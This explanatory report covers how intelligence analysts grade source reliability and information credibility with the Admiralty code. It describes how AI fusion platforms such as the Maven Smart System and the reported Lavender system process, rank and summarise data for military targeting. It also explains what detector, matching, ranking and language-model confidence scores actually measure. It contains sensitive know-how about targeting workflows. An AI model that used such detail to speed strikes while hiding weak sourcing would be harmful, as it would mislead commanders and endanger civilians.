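# Confidence scores and source credibility in AI-assisted military intelligence fusion

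## How do intelligence analysts grade a source, and what counts as verified?

Military intelligence is information about an adversary or an area of operations that specialists have collected, checked and interpreted so that a commander can act on it. Intelligence staff combine material from satellites and drones, intercepted radio traffic, informants, news sites and social media into one account, a process called fusion. Armed forces now do parts of this work with artificial intelligence (AI) software that detects objects in imagery, matches records across databases and ranks the results for a human analyst. Such software often attaches a confidence score to its output, a number that estimates how likely the result is to be correct. The score does not necessarily reflect whether the original source was credible. To judge that, analysts use a much older two-character grade known as the Admiralty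 code. Forces that use these systems now have to work out how the grade and the score relate, and what an analyst loses when a screen shows only the score.

### The kinds of intelligence and their fusion

Intelligence services sort their material by how they collected it. In the UK Ministry of Defence's intelligence manual for British forces, *JDP 2-00 (4th Edition)* (2023), a "discipline" is a method of collection, while a "source" is a single line of reporting, such as one agent or one intercepted channel. Two agents are therefore two sources within one discipline.

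Human intelligence comes from people, through debriefings, interrogations, the handling of agents, liaison and covert observation. Signals intelligence comes from electromagnetic emissions. It includes intercepted speech and data, as well as emissions from radars, missile guidance systems and other equipment, which analysts identify by comparing the emissions with signatures in a database. Imagery intelligence starts from still pictures or video taken by sensors on the ground, on ships, on aircraft or in space. The ministry counts a picture as intelligence only after an imagery analyst has worked on it. Smaller disciplines include acoustic intelligence and the sampling of air for nuclear traces.

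Open-source intelligence (OSINT) covers whatever the public can lawfully see, hear, read or request. It also includes unclassified material with limited circulation, such as paywalled articles, members-only forums and proprietary data that companies collect. An anonymous video and a subscription database of ship movements both count as OSINT.

Sources also differ in how much control an intelligence service has over them. NATO's *AJP-2*, the alliance's general doctrine on intelligence, distinguishes controlled sources, which staff can task directly, uncontrolled sources, which they cannot, and casual sources, who volunteer information. Casual sources, which include much of social media, call for caution because the collector has no reporting history to check them against.

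In an invented example of fusion, a satellite image shows forty new vehicles at a depot. An intercepted call from the depot mentions a fuel delivery, a farmer tells a patrol that soldiers arrived on Tuesday, and an anonymous account posts a video of military trucks on the road to the depot. An analyst who combines the four can report that a battalion reached the depot on Tuesday, which none of them establishes alone.

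An adversary finds it harder to fool several collection methods than one, but the Ministry of Defence cautions that deception planners know this and now plan deceptions across multiple sources. Fusion also "disguises the source of the material", in the ministry's words, which matters a good deal once software does the fusing. The ministry counts this as an advantage, because a product that does not expose its sources can carry a lower security marking and reach more readers. Yet the same manual recommends source referencing to make a product more auditable, and obliges staff to tell recipients when intelligence is uncorroborated. These aims conflict. A commander who reads only that a battalion reached the depot on Tuesday cannot tell that a quarter of the evidence came from an account nobody had heard of. Someone therefore has to assess each piece of evidence before it is fused, and keep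 a record of the assessment.

### The Admiralty code

Analysts grade a source during evaluation, the step after collection and before they draw conclusions. They assign a letter and a digit. The letter rates source reliability, which is how far a source deserves trust, judged by its record, competence and access. The digit rates information credibility, which is how likely a particular item is to be true, judged by corroboration and by its fit with what is already known. People often use "source credibility" to mean either or both, which is harmless in conversation but causes problems in databases.

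The fullest public definitions come from a January 2003 NATO standard on intelligence reports. The two tables below condense its text, which the researcher Valentina Dragos reproduces in *STANAG 2511*.

| Letter | Source reliability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | A tried and trusted source |
| B | Usually reliable | Successful in the past, with some doubt left in a particular case |
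| C | Fairly reliable | Used occasionally; deserves some degree of confidence |
| D | Not usually reliable | Used before, and unreliable more often than not |
| E | Unreliable | Used before, and unworthy of any confidence |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | Never used before |

| Digit | Information credibility | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | Certainly has a different origin from the existing information on the subject |
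| 2 | Probably true | Independence not guaranteed, but earlier reports make the item likely enough |
| 3 | Possibly true | Too little confirmation, but no conflict with the target's known behaviour |
| 4 | Doubtful | Tends to conflict with earlier reports or established behaviour |
| 5 | Improbable | Positively contradicts earlier reports, or conflicts markedly with established behaviour |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | Offers no basis for comparison |

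F and 6 mean that the evidence does not yet permit a judgement, though newcomers tend to read them as the worst marks. An E source has a bad record, whereas an F source has none, as with an agent on the first day of work or a social media account that no analyst has seen before. The Ministry of Defence states explicitly that even an F6 item is not worthless, so the analyst must weigh it in the context of the question at hand. Storing the letters as the numbers one to six, a natural choice in a spreadsheet, wrongly ranks a source with no record below one known to be unreliable.

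Evaluators give letter grades to organisations and sensors as well as people. For a human source, they consider motive, expertise and access. For an organisation such as a news outlet, they rely largely on the accuracy of its past reporting. They grade a sensor on its technical capabilities and limits, and the grade needs regular review because equipment ages and develops faults, and an adversary may feed it signals designed to exploit its particular characteristics. For these reasons, even a camera with an excellent record can drop from A to C.

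When analysts give an item a digit of 3, 4 or 5, they are comparing it with the existing picture, because nobody has the truth to compare it with. If an enemy unit has stayed in barracks for two years and then moves out overnight, the first accurate report of the move conflicts with everything on file and may well get a 4 or a 5 at first. The ministry tells staff to evaluate contradictory information anyway and to regrade items as more reports come in, since something that looked improbable for lack of corroboration can become credible later.

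### From the Admiralty to NATO

The code takes its name from the Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy. Ewen Montagu, who worked in British naval intelligence during the Second World War, credited it to John Godfrey, then the director of the Naval Intelligence Division. *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, a blog post by pangearesearch, dates it to 1939 and explains that reports were pouring in from ships, agents and allied services, and the director wanted a way to mark their quality without writing a paragraph of caveats on each. The wartime origin is well attested, but the evidence for the exact year is weaker.

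NATO carried the scheme into its standards, including the 2003 text, and later moved it into a broader publication, AJP-2.1, which replaced STANAG 2511 on this point. The current wording is not public. NATO issued an open edition of *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* in 2016, but the editions of November 2021 and May 2022 are restricted. Outsiders can read in detail a ratification draft of the doctrine from the preceding decade, together with national manuals such as the British one.

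The definitions of the letters have hardly changed across these texts, but those of the digits have. The NATO draft defines a 1 as "completely credible", with no mention of a second source, whereas the British manual of 2023 keeps the older wording, "confirmed by other sources". Grade 4 has changed as well. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024) prints descriptions that assign a 4 to an item that is possible but on which no other information exists. Under the 2003 definitions, an item with nothing to compare it to would more naturally be a 6. The same grade may therefore mean different things in different services, which is presumably why the Ministry of Defence advises staff to learn how their partners grade. A system that ingests grades from several countries would need to account for the definitions each one used.

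### Why the letter and the digit stay apart

Suppose an agent with six years of accurate reporting says that a battalion left its depot on Wednesday. A satellite image from Thursday shows the vehicles still parked there, and intercepts from the depot continue as before. An analyst would grade the report A5, meaning that the source is completely reliable but the information is improbable. The analyst should neither accept the report because of the agent's record nor discard it. The agent may have made an honest mistake, or the enemy may have discovered the agent and begun supplying false information. The agent may also be right, and the vehicles in the image may be decoys, with a radio operator left behind to keep transmitting. Each possibility calls for different further collection, which is worth the effort because the source is rated A.

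An informant who has repeatedly sold invented stories might report that a general visited the depot on Tuesday. If an intercept and a drone video, neither connected to the informant, show the same visit, the report is graded E1. Staff can use the information because the intercept and the video support it, but this hardly makes the informant's next unsupported story more believable.

Combining the letter and digit into a single score would hide the difference. If A counts as one and E as five, adding the digit gives a score of six for the A5 report, the E1 report, and a C3 report, which is a middling claim from a middling source. Yet the A5 report signals a conflict that somebody must investigate, the E1 report is ready for use, and the C3 report is weak.

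A second reason to separate reliability from credibility is to keep one rating from influencing the other, and NATO instructs staff to consider them independently. If an evaluator gives an item a 2 because it came from an A source, the source's reputation is counted twice, and a later reader will take the 2 as a sign of corroboration that never happened. In experiments, officers have trouble following this rule. Icard reports that they treat the two ratings as strongly correlated.

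A trustworthy source is a reason to believe a report, so any sensible estimate of whether the report is true must use both ratings. The rule that they be assigned separately still allows this, because the analyst combines them in a later step. The code has thirty-six possible combinations and no formula for converting any of them into a probability, so B2 does not translate into 80 per cent or any other figure.

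### Probability and analytic confidence

When analysts move from individual reports to a conclusion, they make two further judgements. The first is how probable an event is. British defence analysts must express this in fixed terms tied to numerical ranges. "Likely" or "probably" means roughly 55 to 75 per cent, "highly likely" means 80 to 90, and "remote chance" means 5 per cent or less. In the NATO draft, "likely" covers 60 to 90 per cent and "highly likely" anything above that, so an 85 per cent chance is "highly likely" in the British manual but "likely" in the NATO one.

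The second is analytic confidence, an analyst's stated view of how well founded a judgement is, usually given as low, moderate or high. The Ministry of Defence bases it on the information behind the assessment, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the situation. In the NATO draft, high confidence requires good information from several collection capabilities, while low confidence applies when the information is fragmentary or the collection is of dubious reliability.

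Two estimates can give the same probability but rest on very different evidence. One analyst might give a battalion a 50 per cent chance of crossing the river this week because excellent reporting shows that its commander has not made up his mind. Another might give the same figure because almost no reporting exists. A commander using these estimates should treat them quite differently, because another day of collection could change the second one considerably.

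| Judgement | What it is about | How analysts express it | In the depot example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source reliability | The source | A to F | The farmer has never reported before: F |
| Information credibility | One item | 1 to 6 | The satellite image independently supports the farmer's account: 1 |
| Probability | An event or hypothesis | A percentage or a fixed phrase | The battalion is likely to cross the river this week |
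| Analytic confidence | The basis for the judgement | Low, moderate or high | Low, because only one report bears on its plans |

The ministry lists the reliability and credibility of source material among the factors that influence a probability, and poor sources also lower analytic confidence. But readers cannot tell from the probability alone how good the sources were, since "likely" may rest on three independent A sources or on one F source. They may not notice the difference, because the British rules require a statement of probability in every intelligence product but let organisations choose which products also carry a statement of analytic confidence.

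The terminology adds to the problem, because "confidence" already had several meanings before software engineers added another. The 2003 NATO standard describes both the letter and the digit as expressing degrees of "confidence". The British manual uses "source confidence" for the two together and treats "analytical confidence" separately.

### What "verified" can mean

In intelligence work, "verified" can mean at least three different things, and an item may be verified in one sense but not the others.

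"Verified" can mean corroborated, which is when staff have compared the item with information from at least one other source and found agreement. This is the old grade 1, and the 2003 definition requires the evaluator to be certain that the new item has a different origin from the information already held. If independence is in doubt, the item can be graded no higher than a 2, however many reports agree with it. This rule guards against circular reporting, in which one original claim returns through several channels and is mistaken for independent confirmation. The Ministry of Defence says this happens in ordinary work when intermediate agencies retransmit a single-source report and each repetition looks like new support. For example, headquarters has three documents but only one source if the farmer's story arrives from the patrol, from a police liaison officer who heard it from the patrol,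 and from a news site that interviewed the same farmer.

"Verified" can also mean authenticated, that is, someone has established that an item is what it purports to be. They may have confirmed, for example, that a video shows a particular road on a particular day, or that the voice on an intercept belongs to a particular officer. Authentication is useful, but it doesn't show that the content is true or complete. The officer may have said something false because he was misinformed or knew who was listening, and an authentic video of trucks doesn't show where they went next.

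"Verified" can also mean that an organisation has checked an item by some procedure and entered it in an official database. In the British system, for instance, geographic data is called foundation geospatial intelligence after a specialist centre has quality-assured it. Services also keep what they call basic intelligence: standing reference files on enemy units, equipment, personalities and infrastructure. These records can go out of date. The ministry states that all intelligence is "time-bound and subject to expiry" and that basic intelligence needs continuous updating. A building that an analyst correctly identified as a barracks years ago may since have become something else, but its entry stays the same until someone updates it.

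Staff judge new reports against basic intelligence, and the lower credibility grades measure conflict with it. An outdated record can therefore look verified while lowering the grade of a true report that contradicts it, though NATO does not spell this out.

The most defensible general meaning of "verified intelligence" is therefore material that a named human process has checked and accepted. A reader then knows whom to ask and what they checked, but not whether the material was true when they checked it or is still true now.

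A classification marking doesn't measure a source's reliability or the credibility of its information. It governs who may see a document, and it often reflects the need to protect a source. NATO accepts that source protection may require staff to disguise where information came from or to classify it higher than normal. A rumour from a first-time agent can thus carry a very high marking because exposure could get the agent killed, even though the rumour is graded F6, meaning that neither reliability nor credibility can be judged. Strong material can also lose its marking after fusion, when the combined product no longer reveals where it came from.

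Open-source material can also be verified. The Ministry of Defence holds that, properly analysed, it is "no less important than protectively marked material", and the same grading code applies to it. A news agency with a long record of accuracy can earn a B. The anonymous video of the trucks starts as an F6 if the analyst has nothing to compare it with. If a satellite pass and an intercept independently place the same trucks on the same road, it becomes an F1. The video is then better supported than most secret material, though it is still publicly available.

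## How do AI systems turn many data streams into one ranked picture?

An analyst who grades the anonymous truck video by hand writes the F next to the claim, where the next reader will see it. A fusion system may put the same video through eight processing steps before anything reaches a commander's screen. Most of those steps produce a new record, so the F reaches the screen only if every program along the way copies it. The steps below are simplified, and real systems combine or reorder them. They show where software can lose a source label, and the evidence about systems in service follows.

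### One video's route to the screen

The video enters through a connector, a small program that copies new material from a stream, a continuing feed such as drone video or social media posts. Engineers call this ingestion. The connector can record the account name, posting time and web address. But if an armed force buys its social media data from a company, the record may include only the company's name. The company may deserve a B for delivering accurate copies of posts even though the account that posted the video is still an F. Anyone who sees only the company's name could mistake the B for a grade of the original source.

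Another program then converts the record to the system's common format. The software can compare streams only after their contents are sorted into the same fields, such as time, place and type of object. A patrol's report may come with an Admiralty grade and a video clip with none, so the designers have to decide whether to include a field for the grade. If they don't, the conversion program discards the grade or moves it to a free-text comment that later programs ignore. If they make the field compulsory, somebody has to choose a default for ungraded records. A default of C for all open-source material would rate an account with no history as fairly reliable.

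Next, a computer-vision model (software trained to recognise objects in pictures) draws a box around each truck and attaches a confidence score of, say, 0.96. The score applies only to the recognition of trucks in the image, not to the credibility of the account that posted it. The new record, "military truck, 0.96", may list the detector as its origin. Text can lose its original source in a similar way. If a patrol writes that a farmer said soldiers arrived at the depot on Tuesday, an extraction program may store the soldiers, the depot and the day but leave out the farmer, which makes a second-hand claim look like an observation.

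The software also tries to match the detection to something already on file, such as a road, a person or a military unit. It compares location, markings and time, and picks the closest candidate. Suppose it links the trucks to a battalion whose file analysts have compiled and checked over several years. A colleague who opens that file will find the trucks among verified entries and may well assume that somebody checked them too. But the match is an estimate, and if the system stores only the closest candidate, the colleague can't see when another battalion was nearly as likely.

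Merging joins the records that seem to describe one event. Suppose the anonymous account's phone video is sharp and gets a detection score of 0.96, an image from a high-altitude drone gets 0.84, and a satellite image taken through haze gets 0.60. A program that averages the three reports 0.80. The phone video scores highest because the scores depend on the clarity of the picture, not on the source, and a reader who sees only 0.80 can't work this out. If two more accounts repost the video, a program that doesn't detect reposts will list five sources for the convoy when there are three, which is an automated form of circular reporting.

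A ranking formula then ranks the merged record against thousands of others. It might favour high scores, recent reports or valuable types of target, and a careful designer might make it rank reports from weak sources lower. The analyst still sees a single position in a list, which could belong to a well-sourced report of a minor target or a rumour about a major one.

On the map, the item becomes a symbol, and a truck seen in a drone feed may look exactly like one reported by an anonymous account. The source record may be one click away, but a busy user may never open it.

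Finally, a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write and answer questions, may summarize the top items in a paragraph. It can include the F grade only if the earlier steps kept it in the records the model receives. Even then, the summary may omit the grade or use "reports indicate" for both an intercept and an anonymous post.

Staff can undo some of these losses more easily than others. If the system keeps the original post and links every later record back to it, readers can still find the source, though they may miss it when they are in a hurry. If the connector never stored the account name, staff can't recover it from the map.

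### The Maven Smart System

The US military's main platform of this kind is the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, traces it to Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, starting with sorting through drone footage. Google initially supplied technology but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, soon became the main industry partner. "Maven" still refers to the wider programme, which includes separate target-recognition software. The Smart System is the platform where users see that software's output alongside the other data.

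The Maven Smart System has spread quickly. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites a senior Pentagon official who put the figure at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations for a region or function) already had the system by March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In October, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the Marine Corps had since opened it to all its commands. Poland signed a contract for the software in November, according to *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026).

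In 2024, US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 distinct data sources through Maven, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which CSIS cites. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has "increased significantly" since, but gave no new figure. The sensor types CSIS considers relevant to targeting include drone video, several kinds of radar, signals intelligence and documents. For the 2026 war in Iran, Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) lists radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and "other sources". Neither CSIS nor Klare mentions social media, though Klare's "other sources" could include it.

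A "data source" in this count appears to be a whole stream, which may contain any number of sources in the British manual's sense. A feed of agent reports could count as one of the 179 even if it contained reports from fifty agents graded from A to F. The figure therefore indicates how much material the software has to reconcile, but not how much of it is credible.

Once the data are in, computer-vision models look for potential targets in live satellite or drone video and mark each one with a yellow box on the user's screen. Human analysts remain responsible for reviewing these labels, a process CSIS describes as quick and straightforward. Their review can catch a detector that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, but it doesn't grade the source. An analyst can correctly confirm that a box surrounds a building without knowing who uses the building today. US intelligence maps reportedly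 had that information wrong before the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. It is also unclear what the equivalent check would be for a claim that software has extracted from a written report.

Public accounts describe two kinds of ranking. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user selects a detected target and compares the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it by distance, fuel and time to strike. An algorithm can propose and rank these options. Klare reports that commanders can also generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can review damage reports and produce new lists within minutes. Neither ranking measures how well the evidence supports a target, so a command post could top the list for its strategic importance even if the evidence that it is there is weak.

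### The language-model layer

Palantir added language models to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which gives users interactive assistants, a way to build new functions without writing code, and a tool for analysing documents they upload. CSIS also describes an example that Palantir published in March 2026, in which another company's AI system produced detections, Maven ingested them, and an assistant answered questions about them in ordinary language. Two programs, the detection system and Maven, were therefore between the camera and the assistant. Uploaded documents pose a simpler problem because they bypass the established streams and carry only the source information that the user left in them.

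Until this year, the model behind these tools was Anthropic's Claude. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, explains in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that it worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software than an independent agent, and had no connection to weapons. It turned masses of unstructured material into readable text. This is a more modest role than selecting targets, but summarising still affects which details a reader sees, and a short summary tends to omit source grades.

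In early 2026 Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. A federal court upheld that designation in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Marine Corps had already told Rozouvan and Barton that it would not use Claude in Maven, as they report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. Accounts differ on when others stopped using it. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said in September that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago", according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026) relays a BBC report from early October in which former service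 members and contractors said staff had still been using Claude heavily for data analysis the week before.

By 11 October the Pentagon had finished replacing Anthropic's Claude, according to Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar. In *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026), Sankar lists models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as Nvidia's Nemotron, and says that the people who build an application choose its model. Two headquarters could therefore feed the same reports to different models and receive summaries that treat the sources differently. Kahn, who studies the human tendency to defer to machines, worries about the switch because staff learned through trial and error which of Claude's answers to double-check. They may keep looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones.

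### NATO's version

NATO finalised its purchase of a separate version of Palantir's Maven Smart System in March 2025. According to Rozouvan's *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*, the alliance announced that the software would improve "intelligence fusion and targeting", among other things. NATO installed it at one headquarters after another, but Vice Admiral James Morley, the deputy commander at Norfolk, was cautious about it in March 2026. "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us," he said, adding that staff needed to be careful about how they entered and extracted data.

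The system reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026. It runs on NATO's own servers and supports models from the French company Mistral and from Meta. Rozouvan, in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, adds that it complies with two NATO data standards, STANAG 4774 and STANAG 4778. STANAG 4774 defines a machine-readable confidentiality label, and STANAG 4778 defines a way to bind such information to the data it describes. So NATO has at least one kind of label meant to stay attached to an item as it moves between systems, but compliance with the two standards doesn't establish whether an Admiralty grade also stays attached.

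### The case for fusion

Still, analysts have reason to use the software, because there is more data than they can review themselves. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones recorded footage around the clock. Nobody ever watched some of it, so it was of no use, however reliable its source.

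Combining the streams by hand was also slow. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, recalled spending 97 per cent of the time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. These figures are one officer's estimate, but if software cut collection to half the working day, the time for analysis would grow more than sixteenfold. Analysts used to consult several disconnected systems, sometimes through printouts from terminals in different places. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" of them. People also lose source labels when they copy findings between screens, and a single system at least gives designers one place to keep those labels.

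People can also miss links between sources. In the depot example, the farmer's account, the intercept and the satellite image might sit in three databases that different teams use, and nobody would connect them. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. A person who watches one feed for one shift is unlikely to notice that the same trucks return every ninth night.

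In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. The total passed 13,000 in 38 days. An anonymous official in Manson's book says language models increased targeting speed another fivefold, on top of the tenfold gain from computer vision.

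CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". But its evidence covers time, staffing and the number of targets, and it does not compare error rates with and without the system. Whether quality holds up depends partly on whether a force uses the time it saves to check sources or to strike more targets. The first day in Iran suggests that the United States used a good share of that time to strike more targets.

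Sankar says in Stan's article that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. That is a little over 14 seconds per strike. Sankar rejects the idea that AI picks the targets, and other staff may have examined each one beforehand. If they haven't, 14 seconds is barely enough to open a source record, let alone check whether two reports came from the same informant. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House, who fears that human approval of targets could become "a mere formality".

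### Lavender and the Israeli army's response

Maven's publicly described detections are mostly of objects and places. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham described an Israeli system called Lavender that scored people, in the Israeli-Palestinian outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the army relied on it early in the war in Gaza. They said it used surveillance data to rate almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on the likelihood of being a militant, and at its peak marked about 37,000 people as suspects. They also said that a sample check had found it right about 90 per cent of the time, and that officers sometimes spent around 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

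If that description is right, Lavender was an extreme case of the averaging problem. An officer could not tell from a high rating whether it rested on an intercepted order or on a pattern of phone contacts that a relative or neighbour might share. The reported 90 per cent figure describes the list as a whole, so it doesn't show which names rested on weak evidence.

The army rejected this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, denied that it was a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack, and denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It said analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders have only anonymous testimony from people who say they used the system and an official denial from the institution responsible for it. In both accounts, software combines several sources on one person. The accounts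 differ on how much checking followed, and the harm from a lost source label depends heavily on that checking.

### What outsiders can and cannot tell

Public accounts of Maven explain in fair detail what its users can do, but they explain much less about how it handles evidence. A CSIS explainer, drawing on video demonstrations, Manson's book and unpublished Palantir documentation, lists six baseline capabilities: battlespace management, target management, AI-enabled planning, computer-vision detection, assisted disclosure to partners, and generative AI. The list, which is explicitly incomplete, does not include source evaluation. The explainer, Klare's article and the reports on NATO's version do not explain how Maven weights a satellite image against an informant's report, or whether a user who selects a target can see the grade of the material behind it.

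This omission is only weak evidence that the features are missing, because an armed force has good reason to keep its rules for weighting sources secret. An adversary could use them to plant false reports. According to the same explainer, users can move easily between sensor types, which suggests that they can at least see which kind of stream an item came from. That would let an analyst tell a drone image from an intercept, but not an agent with six years of accurate reporting from a new one.

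An outsider would need access to the system or its technical documentation to find out whether the Admiralty letter and digit have their own fields in the data, whether merging removes duplicates that share an origin, and whether a generated summary links each sentence to a report. Usage logs could show how often people open the source record before they approve a target. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) reviewed a range of military decision-support tools in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, including the Palantir platform that now supplies Maven's language models, and acknowledged that they lacked exact information about how each one works. They urge commanders to ask how the data were collected and how often they are updated, and warn that commanders may not understand the system's details either.

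## What does a machine's confidence score measure?

The 0.96 beside the trucks in the anonymous video may appear on the same screen as scores from record-matching software, a search engine or a language model. The scores look comparable if they all run from 0 to 1, but each program estimates something different, and none estimates whether the source should be believed.

### Five scores that can share a screen

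An image detector's class score estimates whether a box on a picture holds an object of the named type. The box's position also matters. In *Query2Uncertainty*, a study of detectors for self-driving vehicles, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) count a detection as correct only if the centre of its box lies within two metres of the real object's centre. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), on finding people in infrared images, notes that having to locate objects as well as name them makes a detector's confidence harder to check than that of a program that only names what is in a picture. The trucks would get the same 0.96 if the video were three years old, and perhaps if they were good decoys.

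A match score estimates whether two records describe the same person, unit or thing. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues, 2025) uses a model whose output runs from 0 for no match to 1 for a match. An output of 0.02 therefore indicates near-certainty that the records differ, though a user accustomed to detectors might read it as uncertainty. Other tools return a similarity measure, which is not a probability. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) describes one such tool and adds a separate confidence measure, based partly on the gap between the best candidate and the runner-up.

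A search engine's relevance score estimates how well a document fits a query, often only relative to other documents. According to *Explain then Rank* (2024), developers train almost all neural ranking models to put documents in the right order, so the size of a score need not mean anything. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 produce the same list as 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. *CREST* (2025), a study of searches through trouble reports at the telecoms company Ericsson, warns that scores without a consistent meaning become a problem once software combines them, applies a cut-off or shows them to users. Relevance also has little to do with truth. A search for the battalion at the depot should return both a false report of its arrival and the army's denial near the top, because both are about that subject.

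A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the probability of a whole answer as a product:

p(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(token T)

Each token's probability depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. Multiplying ten probabilities of 0.95 gives 0.60, and multiplying twenty gives 0.36, so a longer sentence scores lower even if it is just as accurate. Developers often correct for length by taking the T-th root, where T is the number of tokens, which gives 0.95 in both cases. With or without this correction, the score measures how predictable the wording was. If a summary could begin equally well with "the battalion" or "the unit", the two openings split the probability, so each scores lower even though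 the choice doesn't affect accuracy.

Many commercial models do not expose their token probabilities, as Derner (2026) notes in *CATWAY*, a study of robots that follow written instructions. Developers can instead ask the model how sure it is and display the number it writes, known as stated or verbalised confidence. They can also ask the same question ten times and count how often the answers agree. But all ten answers often agree, which gives a score of 100 per cent whether the question is easy or hard.

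A model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, and vice versa, so the two are not interchangeable. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) compared them for GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1 and found similar calibration, with stated confidence often slightly better calibrated. It also found that if a model reasons in writing and names an option before giving its final answer, the token probability of that answer becomes biased, because the model is largely repeating itself.

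Even a well-calibrated stated probability can measure the wrong thing. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes a test that compared models' probabilities for answers such as the names of states and countries with how often each name occurs in a body of text. A model could score perfectly on that test and still be unable to estimate the probability that an event had happened.

| Score | What it estimates | In the depot example |
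|---|---|---|
| Detector's class score | Whether a box holds an object of the named type | The box holds a military truck |
| Match score | Whether two records describe the same thing | The trucks belong to the battalion on file |
| Relevance score | How well a document fits a query | The report is about the depot |
| Token probability | How predictable the wording is | "Tuesday" was a likely next word |
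| Stated confidence | Usually, whether the answer is right | The model writes that it is 90 per cent sure the report says Tuesday |

Every entry in the last column could be correct even if the battalion never arrived. An average of the five numbers would have no clear meaning. A rule that hides everything below 0.8 would apply a different standard to each program.

### How testers check a score

A score is calibrated if it matches the share of cases that prove correct. About 80 per cent of detections that score 0.8, for example, should be real. Testers can check this only across many cases, because one outcome reveals very little. If a claim with a score of 0.7 turns out to be false, 0.7 may still have been a good estimate. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) had to simulate the cases in *ProbabilityBench* to know the true probability of each one.

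With real data, testers need a score for every case and a verdict on whether the output was correct. They sort the cases into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share that was correct. They then average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b, N is the total number of cases, and the sum runs over all bins. A perfectly calibrated score has an ECE of zero. The table below shows the calculation for an invented test of a truck detector.

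| Scores in the bin | Cases | Average score | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.69 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.70 to 0.89 | 60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 100 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| All | 200 | 0.84 | 0.74 | | ECE = 0.10 |

An analyst who took the scores in the top bin at face value would expect four mistakes in a hundred detections and get sixteen.

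The ECE depends on where testers draw the bins, and because it is an average, it can be low even when the scores in one bin are far from the actual accuracy. When Kamsteeg and colleagues used a model to match records of products, songs, citations and companies, they found a low ECE, between 0.004 and 0.055. But the model gave nearly every pair a score close to 0 or 1, so the few scores in between hardly affected the average. On one set of product records, the score and the accuracy in the worst bin differed by about 0.93.

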